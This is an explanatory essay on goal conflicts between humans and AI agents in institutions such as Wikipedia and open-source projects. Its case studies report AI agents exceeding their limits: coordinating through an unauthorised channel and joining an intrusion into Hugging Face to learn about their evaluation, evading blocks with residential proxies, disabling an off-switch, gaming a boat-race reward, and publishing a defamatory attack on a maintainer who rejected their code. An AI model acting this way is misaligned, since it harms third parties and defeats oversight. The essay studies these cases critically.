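# Goal conflicts between humans and AI agents in shared institutions, and the safeguards proposed to resolve them

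## What a goal conflict is and what institutions do about it

AI agents are programs that choose and carry out a series of actions towards an objective with little step-by-step direction from a person. They now work inside encyclopedias, software projects, shops, markets and offices. People designed the rules of those places for other people, who have names, get tired, dislike embarrassment and can do only so much in a day. A goal conflict exists when one party can advance its objective only by hindering another's. People have always had such conflicts, and they have built courts, contracts and codes of conduct to contain them. It is still unclear whether those arrangements work when one party is an AI agent.

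### The parties

The broadest term for such a program is "machine actor", which covers anything from a short script that corrects spelling to a full AI agent, as long as its actions count inside an institution. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what can go wrong when many AI systems interact, describes a small case that involves other people as well as the user. An AI assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest.

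The assistant is the machine actor. The company that runs it and can switch it off is the operator, and the diner it books for is the principal. The operator and principal are often the same person, as when someone runs a program on a laptop for private use. Third parties are those who are affected by the bookings but neither run the assistant nor benefit from it, here the restaurant owners with empty tables and the family that found every place full. The institution is the practice of reserving tables. In general, an institution is a lasting set of rules, with ways of applying them, that governs how several parties act together. Some of the rules may be written (cancel by six or lose the deposit) and some are custom (one party, one table).

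The custom of booking only one table never needed much enforcement, because booking twelve by telephone takes most of an evening. That effort deterred people much as a rule would. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes the same effect in science, where the effort of producing manuscripts used to limit the number reviewers had to read. An agent that writes papers very quickly removes that limit without breaking any of the journal's rules.

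Words such as "goal" and "objective" describe observable behaviour when they apply to a program. A pricing program has the goal of a higher margin if its choices tend to raise the margin and change when the margin drops. Having a goal in this sense doesn't require consciousness or feeling, so a thermostat has one too.

### Where the conflicts come from

The most common source of goal conflict is an instruction that doesn't cover every situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares what a designer specifies for an AI system with the contract between an employer and a worker. In economic theory, the ideal contract is complete, meaning that it sets the worker's reward for every action in every state of the world and somebody can enforce it, but hardly anyone can write one. Even a promise to pay $200 for a hundred pounds of peas next Tuesday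 leaves open what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas turn up rotten. An agreement or instruction with such gaps is called an incomplete contract.

Economists have several explanations for the gaps in contracts. People cannot foresee everything, and working out and drafting more clauses costs money. A clause is useless if it depends on facts a court could not verify. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later and would rather renegotiate then, or let a judge fill it in. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a counterpart for nearly all of this in the reward function, the formula that assigns a value to what a system does. Designers overlook cases or economise on engineering, and no known technique can turn some of the things they care about into a reward. When OpenAI rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game, the program circled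 a group of targets, collecting points, and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard such errors as routine and largely unavoidable, so better drafting will reduce them but not eliminate them.

Adding more measurement can make matters worse. If a school pays teachers by test results, they spend more time on test preparation and less on teaching that tests don't measure. Economists who studied this problem concluded that it may be better to weaken or drop the reward for the measurable task. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to self-driving cars. A designer can easily reward a fast arrival but has trouble rewarding courtesy to other drivers, so a strong reward for speed may make the car less courteous.

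People can work under incomplete contracts because laws and social norms fill the gaps. Suppose a robot that has learned to carry boxes across an empty room finds a vase in its way. Its reward covers only the boxes, so it goes straight through the vase. A human mover with the same contract walks around it, even though the contract doesn't mention vases. The employer may deduct the damage, other employers may hear of it, and the mover would feel stupid. A court would also read a duty of care into the agreement, which lawyers call an implied term. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people actually value) will need similar support from outside the reward. They doubt that anyone could install the right norms in advance, because those norms depend on the circumstances. If the boxes held equipment for trauma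 patients, nobody would mind a broken vase, unless it was sacred and the patients believed that breaking it would anger the gods.

In 2018, the typical system in such thought experiments had only its reward to guide it. Agents that run on language models have been trained on a lot of text about how movers treat vases, which probably closes part of the gap between them and a human mover. The remaining difference is that the mover has something to lose.

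Conflict also arises when an agent follows a clear instruction to the letter. The assistant that books the whole town does what its user wants but causes trouble for everyone else. Hammond and colleagues point out that aligning each agent with its own principal cannot prevent conflict if the principals' interests diverge. They expect loyal agents to reproduce the mixture of cooperation and competition found among humans. The same problem arises with lawyers, and legal systems respond by limiting what a lawyer may do for a client.

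Goal conflicts can also arise from objectives that nobody gave the agent. Törnberg's example is from July 2026, when about 1,200 AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations were supposed to work in isolation. They found an unauthorised channel, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and, on his reading, came to share objectives beyond their assigned tasks. Around 700 of them took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information about the evaluation system. However, an agent that is told to do well on a test and tries to find out how the test works may only be exploiting a hole in its instructions. In that case the remedy is better instructions, whereas objectives that form among agents require someone to monitor what the agents do together.

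### A game with two diners

With game theory, we can state more exactly what is wrong when objectives clash. Suppose Ada and Bo each have a booking assistant and both want to eat out on the same Saturday. Each assistant can book one table or every table it can get. A payoff is a number for how well an outcome serves a party's objective, and higher is better. The numbers below are illustrative.

| | Bo's assistant books one table | Bo's assistant books every table |
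|---|---|---|
| **Ada's assistant books one table** | Ada 3, Bo 3 | Ada 1, Bo 4 |
| **Ada's assistant books every table** | Ada 4, Bo 1 | Ada 2, Bo 2 |

If both assistants show restraint, Ada and Bo each get a decent table. If only Ada's assistant books every table it can, she can choose from the whole town and Bo takes what is left. If both assistants do this, Ada and Bo each end up with a random half of the tables and many bookings to cancel.

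Ada does better by grabbing, no matter what Bo's assistant does. If it books one table, grabbing gives her 4 instead of 3. If it grabs, grabbing gives her 2 instead of 1. The same is true for Bo, so they end up in the bottom right-hand corner with 2 each. That corner is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. This kind of game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does best by defecting no matter what the other does, though both would gain if both cooperated.

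An outcome lies on the Pareto frontier if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. Three of the four outcomes lie on it. The exception is the outcome where both assistants grab, because both diners could get 3 instead.

Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome off the Pareto frontier in a mixed-motive setting, where the parties' interests partly agree and partly clash. Wars and lawsuits qualify because both sides could have reached the same result with smaller losses. Overfishing a shared lake until it is empty also qualifies. The researchers acknowledge that their definition is broader than the usual meaning of the word.

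In another respect, Hammond and colleagues' definition is narrower than the plain sense of "goal conflict". In the plain sense, Ada and Bo have a conflict before either has booked anything, because the best evening for each comes at the other's expense. Under the definition, they have none until both assistants grab. The outcome with 4 for Ada and 1 for Bo does not count, since any improvement for Bo would leave Ada worse off. Stealing a bicycle does not count either if the thief enjoys it exactly as much as its owner did, because returning it would leave the thief worse off. The definition covers only waste. The plain sense also covers losses that involve no waste, and a good part of what institutions do concerns who bears a loss, whether or not anything was wasted.

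Some failures between machines involve no conflict of goals. Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned one language model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. In simulation, the two models shared the goal of letting the vehicle through but failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this fine-tuning. Hammond and colleagues call this miscoordination, and a shared convention resolves it. They use "collusion" for unwanted cooperation, such as when sellers' programs keep prices high together, which puts the sellers in conflict with their customers.

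The reasoning in the table also assumes that Ada's choice is independent of Bo's, which is less obvious if both assistants run on the same model. Some decision theorists argue that an agent facing a near-copy of itself should expect the copy to choose as it does, and should therefore cooperate. This might help Ada and Bo, but the same reasoning could lead sellers' agents to collude.

### Putting a number on it

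A payoff table needs a full list of choices and outcomes, and in most real disputes nobody has one. Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, propose a score that needs less. They split life into problem areas, because two parties may agree about one thing and clash over another. In each area every party, human or machine, holds at most one goal. For any two parties, *c* is the probability that their goals are incompatible. Each party also has a weight *w* between 0 and 1 for how much the area matters to it. The misalignment of a group in one area is then

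*M* = [sum of *c* × √(*w*₁ × *w*₂) over all pairs] ÷ [number of pairs]

The square root is the geometric mean of the two weights, and it keeps a pair's contribution small when either member hardly cares. The measure for several areas together is the plain average.

One of their examples involves a customer, a large retailer and the retailer's recommender system. In grocery shopping, the three have roughly compatible goals and the score is 0.09. In household goods, the system steers the customer towards clearance items the customer is trying not to buy, and the score rises to 0.42. The average is 0.26.

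In another example with invented numbers, a self-driving car's passenger wants to arrive on time and a pedestrian wants to cross the street safely. The area is the car's speed on this street. The passenger gives it a weight of 0.4 and the pedestrian gives it 0.9. In half of the situations they cannot both have what they want, so *c* is 0.5. The square root of 0.4 × 0.9 is 0.6, and there is only one pair, so the score is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30.

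If the car is added as a third party that faithfully serves the passenger, with the same goal and weight, the passenger and pedestrian still contribute 0.30, the car and pedestrian contribute another 0.30, and the car and passenger contribute nothing. Averaged over three pairs, the score falls from 0.30 to 0.20, even though the pedestrian now also faces a car pursuing the passenger's goal. The score would also be 0.20 if the car had the pedestrian's goal and weight instead, because the formula counts disagreeing pairs regardless of which side the car is on.

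Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out, among other things, power and hierarchy between the parties, positive interactions between goals, and change over time (though one can repeat the measurement). The missing interactions matter for compromise. Slowing down for five seconds would barely affect the passenger and might completely satisfy the pedestrian, but *c* describes only the two goals as they stand and cannot represent an option that both could accept.

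Averaging can also hide a serious conflict. In their own car example, Kierans and colleagues compare a vehicle and a pedestrian across eight problem areas taken from the penalties in a driving simulator. Avoiding a collision with the pedestrian has a weight of 0.50 for the vehicle and 0.99 for the pedestrian, whose weights are the researchers' estimates. If the goals conflict completely, that area alone scores 0.70. The other seven areas, which include red lights and stop signs, matter little to the pedestrian, and including them lowers the pair's average to about 0.21. Group size also affects the score. Two fully opposed parties who care as much as possible score 1, while a thousand split evenly between the same two goals score about 0.5. The score is useful for showing that a shopper and a shop can conflict over clearance goods but not over groceries, but it would be a poor basis for deciding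 who should give way.

### What a safeguard can do

Institutions decide who gives way in a goal conflict. A safeguard is a rule, body or procedure meant to prevent, contain or settle such a conflict. The restaurant case illustrates the four things a safeguard can do.

An institution can control entry. A booking site might accept only accounts that belong to a verified person, or admit AI assistants only from registered operators. This prevents trouble but also shuts out harmless newcomers.

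An institution can monitor its members and sanction, or penalize, those who break a rule. Suppose the site charges a fee worth 2 points to anyone who holds more than one table for the same evening. Grabbing extra tables now gives Ada 2 points instead of 4 if Bo shows restraint, and 0 instead of 2 if he does not. Holding one table is now the better choice in both cases, so in equilibrium each holds one table and gets 3 points. Because grabbing brings an advantage of 1 point before the fee, the site has to catch more than half of the offenders for a 2-point fee to work.

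One safeguard is adjudication, in which someone outside the dispute settles it under known rules. For example, a diner who is charged a fee for holding two reservations will want to contest it if a friend made the second one. The people who write the rules can't anticipate every such case. Human institutions use adjudication to deal with incomplete contracts, which don't specify what should happen in every situation.

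Institutions can also make exchange possible. Suppose Ada's assistant has grabbed all the spare tables, leaving her with 4 and Bo with 1. If reservations are transferable and the payoffs are in money, Bo can pay her to release the spare tables. Going back to 3 each costs Ada 1 and gains Bo 2, so any price between 1 and 2 leaves both better off. At a price of 1.5, Ada ends up with 4.5 and Bo with 1.5. This removes the waste, but Ada still profits from the grab because the bargaining starts from what each side already holds. Exchange also requires rules about who owns what and some assurance that people will keep their promises. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield speculate that designers may one day have to buy a powerful AI system out of its original reward, and some legal proposals would let AI systems hold property and make contracts.

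The best evidence that ordinary people can run safeguards of this kind comes from Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics. She studied common-pool resources, where it is hard to exclude anyone and each user's take leaves less for the rest. According to *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she found irrigation districts, inshore fisheries, alpine pastures and forests under the users' own rules, many of which have lasted for centuries. Her findings contradicted a well-known argument that users would inevitably ruin such resources.

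Ostrom drew eight principles from the arrangements that endured, which *From Firms to Computation* (2025) summarises. One is clear boundaries, both for the resource and for the group with rights to it, which correspond to control of entry. Three others are monitoring, graduated sanctions, and quick and cheap ways to resolve conflicts. A table in the journal *Ecology and Society*, *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, adds that the monitors are users themselves or answer to them at least in part, and that penalties depend on the seriousness and context of the offence. No principle deals specifically with exchange. Of the other four, one is that rules fit local conditions. The rest are about who makes the rules: most of the people affected can take part in changing them, outside authorities respect the users' right to govern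 themselves, and large systems have several layers of organisation.

According to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on her work, users in these communities kept watch and punished offenders for only modest rewards. In her laboratory experiments, many people paid their own money to penalise free-riders.

It is doubtful how much of this applies to machines. Hammond and colleagues report a 2024 experiment in which 15 language models managed a shared fishing lake, a common pasture and a pollution problem. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 per cent of cases. Models have improved a great deal since, so the figure is a poor guide to current ones. Törnberg raises a concern that applies however capable the models are. Ostrom's villagers had names and reputations and expected to meet again next season, but an operator can copy, replace or reconfigure an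 agent at will, so penalising one copy may have no lasting effect. He therefore wants to hold the identifiable people or organisations who operate the agents accountable, with records of what each agent did and which model it ran on. He thinks researchers will have to find out how agents respond to a given set of rules by experiment, comparing matched populations of agents under different rules.

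## Wikipedia: editing programs that need permission

Wikipedia has had written rules for editing programs, which editors call bots, for about twenty years, and these rules hold a person accountable for each bot. The first bot appeared in 2002. Most bots do small repetitive jobs, like repairing links after somebody renames an article. The goal conflicts they cause are usually mundane. One editor wants to make the same change on a hundred thousand pages, and the people who look after those pages may not want it or may not have time to check it. Each language edition can have its own bot policy, and the English edition requires approval before a bot starts work.

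### From request to appeal

Suppose an editor writes a program, TagDateBot, that adds the month to every undated "citation needed" tag so that others can see which claims have gone longest without a source. Under the 2 May 2024 version of Wikipedia's bot policy, the editor must first file a public request explaining precisely what the program will do, how often and how fast it will run, and where other editors agreed that they want this done. The program must be harmless and useful, and must not waste server resources. Its author should be an editor in good standing with experience in this kind of task.

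The Bot Approvals Group decides on the request. Its members are volunteers who have written and run bots. Anyone who wants to join posts an application, other editors discuss it for seven days, and an uninvolved bureaucrat (a volunteer with the power to assign account rights) closes the discussion. Admission used to be looser. *BAG, CU nominations* (2008), in Wikipedia's community newspaper The Signpost, reports that a self-nominated member had hastily approved a bot that broke the bot policy. The incident ended a trial of the admission rules, and nominations moved to the page where the whole community discusses candidates for administrator.

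A member of the group usually allows TagDateBot a short trial first. The operator runs it slowly enough for others to check its edits. The operator also reviews the edits and repairs any mistakes. The group can extend the trial if problems turn up, or skip it when the task is simple and uncontroversial.

Nobody could check every edit. By custom a bot makes at most twenty edits a minute, or 1,200 an hour, without explicit approval for more. If checking one edit takes half a minute, a person would need ten hours to check an hour of TagDateBot's work at that rate. But TagDateBot applies the same few lines of code to every page, so reviewers can learn a lot about its next fifty thousand edits from fifty good ones.

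After approval, a bureaucrat gives the program's account a "bot" flag. The account is separate from the operator's own, its name usually ends in "Bot", and its page must identify the operator. Wikipedia's *User:MajavahBot*, the page of a working bot, names the operator and includes a request for administrators to block the bot if it causes harm. The flag lifts some technical limits and hides the bot's edits by default from the list of recent changes, so they receive less scrutiny.

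The operator remains responsible for everything the bot does and has to repair any damage. "Operator" here means a user account, whose owner can stay anonymous. Wikipedia's leverage is the standing of that account, which may represent years of work.

If TagDateBot starts putting the wrong month on tags, other editors should first use its stop button, if it has one, and talk to the operator. If that fails or the matter is urgent, they should ask administrators to block the bot. Administrators may also block a bot that strays from its approved task. The policy on unapproved programs reads: "Accounts performing automated tasks without prior approval may be summarily blocked by any administrator." A block can still take time. In January 2024, an editor reported a suspected unapproved bot on Wikipedia's bots noticeboard and admitted to lacking the expertise to deal with it. About 31 hours later,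 another editor called it an easy case for a block and noted that the edits were continuing.

Operators can appeal a refusal on the same noticeboard, and anyone can ask for an approved bot to be reviewed again. The discussion may lead to a new approval, a revoked approval or extra conditions. The Bot Approvals Group has no authority over operators, and disputes about their conduct go through Wikipedia's ordinary dispute resolution.

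Under Wikipedia's policy, bots may not normally make changes that depend on context, such as spelling corrections, without supervision. A misspelling may be part of a quotation, for example, and no programmer can foresee every such case. The community makes exceptions, notably for bots that undo vandalism, and has agreed to tolerate their error rate.

### Do the bots fight each other?

The Bot Approvals Group approves tasks one at a time, so two approved bots can still interfere with each other. In *Even Good Bots Fight* (2016), Milena Tsvetkova and colleagues tried to measure how often this happens. They examined every edit in 13 language editions from Wikipedia's first ten years, 2001 to 2010, excluding vandals because their activity follows a different pattern. They then counted reverts, which are edits that undo someone else's by restoring an earlier version of the page, and compared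 bots with human editors.

On English Wikipedia, a bot reverted other bots 105 times on average over the ten years, while a human editor reverted other humans about 3 times. The average for bots was 24 on the German edition and 185 on the Portuguese one. Some pairs of bots kept undoing each other's work for years. Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that even benevolent bots come into conflict without being designed to.

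Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker doubted that the reverts between bots were conflicts. In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (2018), they examined individual cases in context, then sorted the rest by patterns in the edit summaries, the short notes that editors and bots attach to their changes. On the English edition, 45 per cent of these reverts came from fixing double redirects and 49 per cent from maintaining links between languages.

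A redirect is a page that forwards the reader from one title to another. If editors rename an article twice, the oldest title may forward to another redirect, and a bot then changes the first redirect to point directly to the article. If the editors later move the article back to its second title, another bot changes that redirect back. This restores an earlier version of the page, so the method counts it as a revert, although both bots did the same job correctly.

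Links between language editions caused similar traffic, because each edition used to keep its own list of links to the same article in the others. Under the bot policy, most of that work now happens on Wikidata, a database the editions share.

Geiger and Halfaker identified 1.39 per cent of the English reverts as bot fights and could not classify another 1.07 per cent. They think they probably missed some fights. Across all the languages they studied, 3.5 per cent of the reverts were unclassified, looked like fights or had the word "revert" in the summary. If the English share held for the earlier data, one or two of the average bot's 105 reverts would have been part of a fight. This estimate is rough because the two studies did not use identical data.

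The original count of reverts still holds, as does the finding that well-meant bots sometimes conflict. But most of the reverts were maintenance, so they don't support the claim that bots conflict far more than people do. The low rate of conflict is encouraging for prior approval but doesn't prove that approval caused it. Neither study could compare Wikipedia with a version that didn't require approval, and simple bots with narrow tasks might rarely conflict anyway.

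### Rules for programs that write

Fifty good edits in a trial are much weaker evidence about the next fifty when a language model writes them, because a model that cites a source correctly in one paragraph may invent one in the next. Somebody therefore has to read each text and look up its references. Wikipedia's essay on large language models describes an informal social contract in which editors put enough effort into their contributions that others don't have to clean up after them. A reviewer may need an hour to check a chatbot's article that someone pasted in within a minute.

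In August 2025, the English edition began allowing new machine-written pages to be deleted without discussion if no human had properly reviewed them. *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence* lists signs of such pages, including text addressed to the chatbot's user and references that do not plausibly exist. According to Willison (2025), editors adopted a guideline on 24 November 2025 against using language models to write new articles from scratch. It didn't cover existing articles, and many editors considered it a placeholder.

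The third step came on 20 March 2026, when Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models began to forbid editors to use a model "to generate or rewrite article content", except to translate from other editions or improve their own writing. The second exception soon narrowed from "refinements" in the text of 22 March to "basic copyedits" in the version given five days later in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026). *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that more than 40 editors took part in the discussion and overwhelmingly supported the change. The German edition had adopted a similar ban in February with a majority of almost two-thirds, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

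The ban excludes some good text as well as bad, but it allows other uses. One editor, Tilman Bayer, had a model check each day's featured article for errors, and it flagged 56 possible ones in a month. People can review such suggestions before changing the article.

### An agent that objected to its block

In the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist started editing articles about AI safety and long-term forecasting, and created several new ones. The fullest report is *TomWikiAssist*, from The Wikipedian, a blog about Wikipedia. Volunteers who check new articles recognised the writing as machine-made and flagged it on 6 March. The account replied that it was an AI agent, and an editor blocked it. The agent ran on Claude, Anthropic's language model, with OpenClaw, software that lets a model act on its own.

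The editors didn't need the stricter ban on AI text, which was still two weeks away. The November guideline already ruled out new articles written by a model. The agent was also creating articles without approval, as IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) notes, so the old bot policy was enough.

Several days later, the editor who had blocked the account asked on its talk page what the account had been for. A talk page is the discussion page attached to an account, and blocked users can usually still post on theirs. The agent answered at length and volunteered the full name of its supposed operator. Another editor then posted a string of characters that triggers safety features in Claude-based systems and had silenced the agent the first time. This time the agent posted a complaint under the heading "Conduct concerns". It cited Wikipedia's rules on civility, harassment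 and personal attacks, objected to the word "clanker" as a slur, and asked uninvolved editors to take the matter to the administrators. It then lost access to the talk page too.

The agent then wrote more posts on a blog, as another agent had done after a volunteer for the matplotlib software project rejected its code. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes one in which the agent claims that it chose its own topics and was "interrogated about whether I was real enough". A post on the blog also called the block itself fair. It is unclear how much of this protest came from the program. According to Gizmodo, the agent's operator called the ban an overreaction and said that he might have suggested the blog post.

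The complaint had some basis in the rules, since Wikipedia's bot policy says that all of the site's policies apply to bot accounts too. However, under the same policy, operators are not supposed to use a bot's account to answer messages about the bot, because a person should answer them. If the operator had applied for approval, he could also have appealed a refusal in his own name. Instead, the editors faced an awkward problem, because Wikipedia has strict rules against revealing a user's real identity and a program had done so, possibly incorrectly.

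After the second attempt with the string of characters failed, the editor who had used it searched the agent's public code history and found evidence that the operator had changed the code between the two attempts. An off switch inside the program works only as long as the operator leaves it there. The block still worked because Wikipedia enforces it.

### What holds the system up

Wikipedia keeps every earlier version of a page, so an editor can undo most damage in seconds. Administrators can block an account just as easily, and they don't have to prove that it belongs to a machine. Under the bot policy, it is irrelevant whether a bot or a careless human is responsible for fast, error-ridden editing. The Wikipedian quotes an editor who made the same point about AI agents, saying that the response would be the same if a person were only pretending to be one. A shop or a hospital could not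 copy this approach so easily, because payments and operations can't be undone by restoring an earlier version.

Naming the operator matters most for people who want to keep editing. Someone who has edited for ten years and runs three bots has a lot to lose from running a fourth carelessly. Törnberg wants this kind of accountability for agents in general. It does little to deter an operator who never applied and has no standing on the site, since a blocked operator loses only one account. On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which ignored warnings and used residential proxies, connections that make its traffic appear to come from private homes. They blocked it as well.

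Both accounts were easy to spot, and nobody knows how many agents edit unnoticed. Editors could recognize the old bots by their speed, but an agent can edit at a human pace. By late March, more than 36 editors had written over 140 comments in a discussion on how to protect the site from AI agents. Some thought the existing rule on bot-like editing was enough, and others pointed out that it would not catch a slow and careful agent. The approval process is also poorly suited to such programs, even when their operators are honest. A request must state exactly what the bot will do, but TomWikiAssist picked its own topics and wrote whatever they seemed to need.

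This adds to the reading volunteers have to do. The March guideline says that some people write like a language model, so style alone does not justify a sanction and reviewers have to check the text and its sources. An editor quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* said that a growing number of reports to administrators concerned language models and that editors "were being overwhelmed". Editors still have to find the bad text, though the ban lets them remove it with less argument.

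In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, disclosed a larger case. *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that agents it attributes to OpenAI had edited the Foundation's wikis without seeking approval. Almost all the edits were tests in sandboxes, practice pages that ordinary readers never see. A few targeted the settings of a citation tool, apparently so that the agents could use it to fetch data from other sites. The Foundation found no sign that the agents had compromised its systems or used them to coordinate.

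The agents' automated requests caused more trouble than their edits. The agents made millions of requests and crawled millions of pages, mostly on Wikidata and on Wikimedia Commons, a library of images and other media. They also sent hundreds of thousands of queries to Wikidata's search service, which may have contributed to a partial outage in May. Prior approval on the English edition would not have prevented this, because it covers only actions that leave a log entry, such as editing or uploading. The bot policy tells operators to avoid unnecessary requests, but programs that only read pages don't need approval. Requests also can't be reverted as edits can, and the Foundation has to pay for the servers and the investigation.

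Agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems made far more edits to DseWiki, a wiki for German software developers that had become largely inactive, than to Wikipedia. According to Security Affairs' *AI Agents Hijacked German Wiki to Cheat, OpenAI Delayed Disclosure*, researchers counted between 15,000 and 18,000 edits on DseWiki from May to July 2026. Anyone can edit Wikipedia too, but thousands of people monitor its changes, which probably explains part of the difference. The agents may also have used the two sites for different purposes.

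The Wikimedia Foundation wants AI companies to monitor their own agents, and to run them so that non-profit sites can identify them and choose how they interact with the site. Some legal proposals include general registers of AI agents, which could help sites identify them. Wikipedia's bot accounts already do this for agents whose operators declare them.

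## Open-source software: agents against volunteer maintainers

Open-source software projects, like Wikipedia, depend on volunteers. Anyone can read the code, copy it and propose a change, which is called a pull request on GitHub, a website where many projects keep their code. The project's maintainers, who are often unpaid, review the proposal and either merge it into the software or close it. Unlike a Wikipedia edit, a change has no effect until a maintainer accepts it, so anyone proposing one has to convince a particular person. In 2026 several AI agents put pressure on maintainers.

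### A task meant for beginners

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. He described his dispute with an agent in four blog posts titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of cases in which AI caused harm, has copies of the last two.

Shambaugh had noticed that matplotlib could combine arrays of numbers faster if it used a different function. He described the problem and the solution in an issue, an entry in the project's to-do list, and measured the gain. This took him longer than making the change would have. He left the change to somebody else because the project sets aside easy jobs for people who are new to open-source programming. Willison (2026) notes that this one was labelled "Good first issue".

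On 10 February 2026, an account named MJ Rathbun took the job. It belonged to an AI agent running on OpenClaw, the software that TomWikiAssist used on Wikipedia a few weeks later. Rathbun's *First Open Source Contribution* (2026), a post on the agent's blog, describes how the agent first replaced all 52 uses of the old function across 20 files without checking them. The project's automated tests failed almost immediately because the two functions treat some arrays differently. The agent then limited the change to three places where the swap was safe. By its own measurement, the operation now took 13.18 microseconds instead of 20.63, or 36 per cent less time.

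Shambaugh closed the pull request without reviewing the code. Matplotlib required that a human be able to show they understood any new code, because coding agents had brought a surge of poor contributions. He said the issue was for human contributors.

The agent searched Shambaugh's record and found that the project had merged at least seven similar improvements by him, including one that saved only 25 per cent. It then published a post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice and insecurity, and linked to it under the closed pull request. According to Shambaugh, the post presented invented details as facts and used personal information from elsewhere on the internet. He compared this to laboratory tests in which AI models resorted to blackmail, although this agent published its material immediately instead of threatening to.

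In a further post, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), the agent called all this a "counterattack" and listed its next steps, which included considering an appeal to the other maintainers. Shambaugh had told it in the discussion that it should have started by asking for an explanation. So matplotlib had a way to contest a refusal, but the agent did not try it before attacking the person who had refused.

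The agent soon apologised. The blogger DeepakNess quotes its promise to "do better about reading project policies before contributing". The attack stayed online, and the agent kept sending changes to other projects.

### What the two sides wanted

The agent's operator had told it to find bugs in scientific open-source software, fix them and open pull requests. Its objective was to get code merged. The maintainers did not object to faster code, but they had little time for reviewing and wanted a human learner to do this beginner's task. If they merged the agent's change, no newcomer could learn from making it.

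The agent argued that projects should judge code on its merits, whoever wrote it. That principle is reasonable when a project mainly wants the code, but Shambaugh had already worked out the code and wanted a new contributor. A maintainer who spends an hour teaching a student the process may gain a colleague for years, but Shambaugh thought that effort was wasted on "ephemeral AI agents".

The maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worthwhile, so they would have turned down anybody's version. One reader of Shambaugh's blog objected that a human beginner would have been annoyed by this too, and that a refusal on technical grounds would have avoided the quarrel. It might have, but a maintainer has to study a change before refusing it on technical grounds, and matplotlib's rule existed to save that time.

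### Who decided to attack?

Days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously and called the agent a "social experiment". The AI Incident Database's copy of Shambaugh's fourth post reproduces much of the operator's account. The agent ran on a separate virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did. They had told the agent to check GitHub regularly and to blog about its work, so they could read the blog instead of receiving messages. When it reported a comment on its code, they usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

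The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. They also wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but from the context they probably meant "did not". After the agent reported the angry reactions, the operator told it to "act more professional". They didn't explain why they had left the agent running for six more days.

They also published the agent's SOUL.md, the text file an OpenClaw agent reads to learn who it is supposed to be. It began by calling the agent important and continued "Your a scientific programming God!" Its instructions included holding strong opinions, supporting free speech and not letting "humans or AI bully or intimidate you". A section headed "Don't stand down" encouraged the agent to push back when it was right. The file barred being "an asshole" or leaking private information and called everything else "fair game". Nothing in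 it called for attacks on people who reject code. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary it was, since people who want a model to misbehave usually need elaborate tricks to get past its safety training.

Shambaugh estimated a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator's instruction or approval. He put the chance that the operator ordered or approved it at 20 per cent, and the chance that a human pretending to be an agent was responsible at 5 per cent.

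Much of his evidence for autonomy comes from the account's activity on GitHub. The agent worked for 59 hours without a long break and published the attack about eight hours in. It researched and wrote two posts of around a thousand words each, faster than a person could have by hand. The posts read like machine writing, whereas the operator's statement has spelling mistakes and a different kind of apostrophe. The agent also apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if the operator had wanted to stir up trouble.

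On the other side, nobody could verify who the operator was or whether the file was genuine. There were no records of the operator's messages to the agent or its replies, and the operator could have messaged it at any time. Within two hours of the story spreading widely, somebody created a cryptocurrency named after the agent, so the attention could be turned into money, though Shambaugh thought outsiders were probably behind the coin.

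The 59 hours are good evidence against a person typing everything, but a single short message at the right moment would have been enough to order the attack. Shambaugh conceded in an interview, the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, that someone could have steered the agent for part of the time. The style of the posts also suggests that a model wrote the text, but it does not show who had the idea. His figure of 75 per cent is a judgement based on an incomplete record.

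Even if the agent acted alone, it is unclear who made it so combative. The misspelled lines in the file look human-written, and others look machine-written. OpenClaw's standard file includes an invitation for the agent to revise it, and the operator didn't know when the lines about free speech and not standing down had appeared. Shambaugh's best guess was that the operator wrote some lines, the agent added others and nobody kept a close watch.

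He thought the agent's exact degree of autonomy didn't matter for the public, because targeted harassment had become easy either way. One of his readers disagreed, arguing that people can pass off deliberate misconduct as a malfunction if nobody asks who gave the order. Who gave the order also affects which safeguard would help. If the operator ordered the attack, the problem is an old one, and punishing the operator would deter others. If the file drifted, somebody has to check on the agent while it runs. By the operator's own account, nobody did, because the operator had told the agent to stop asking before it replied.

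### A code of conduct without anyone to hold to it

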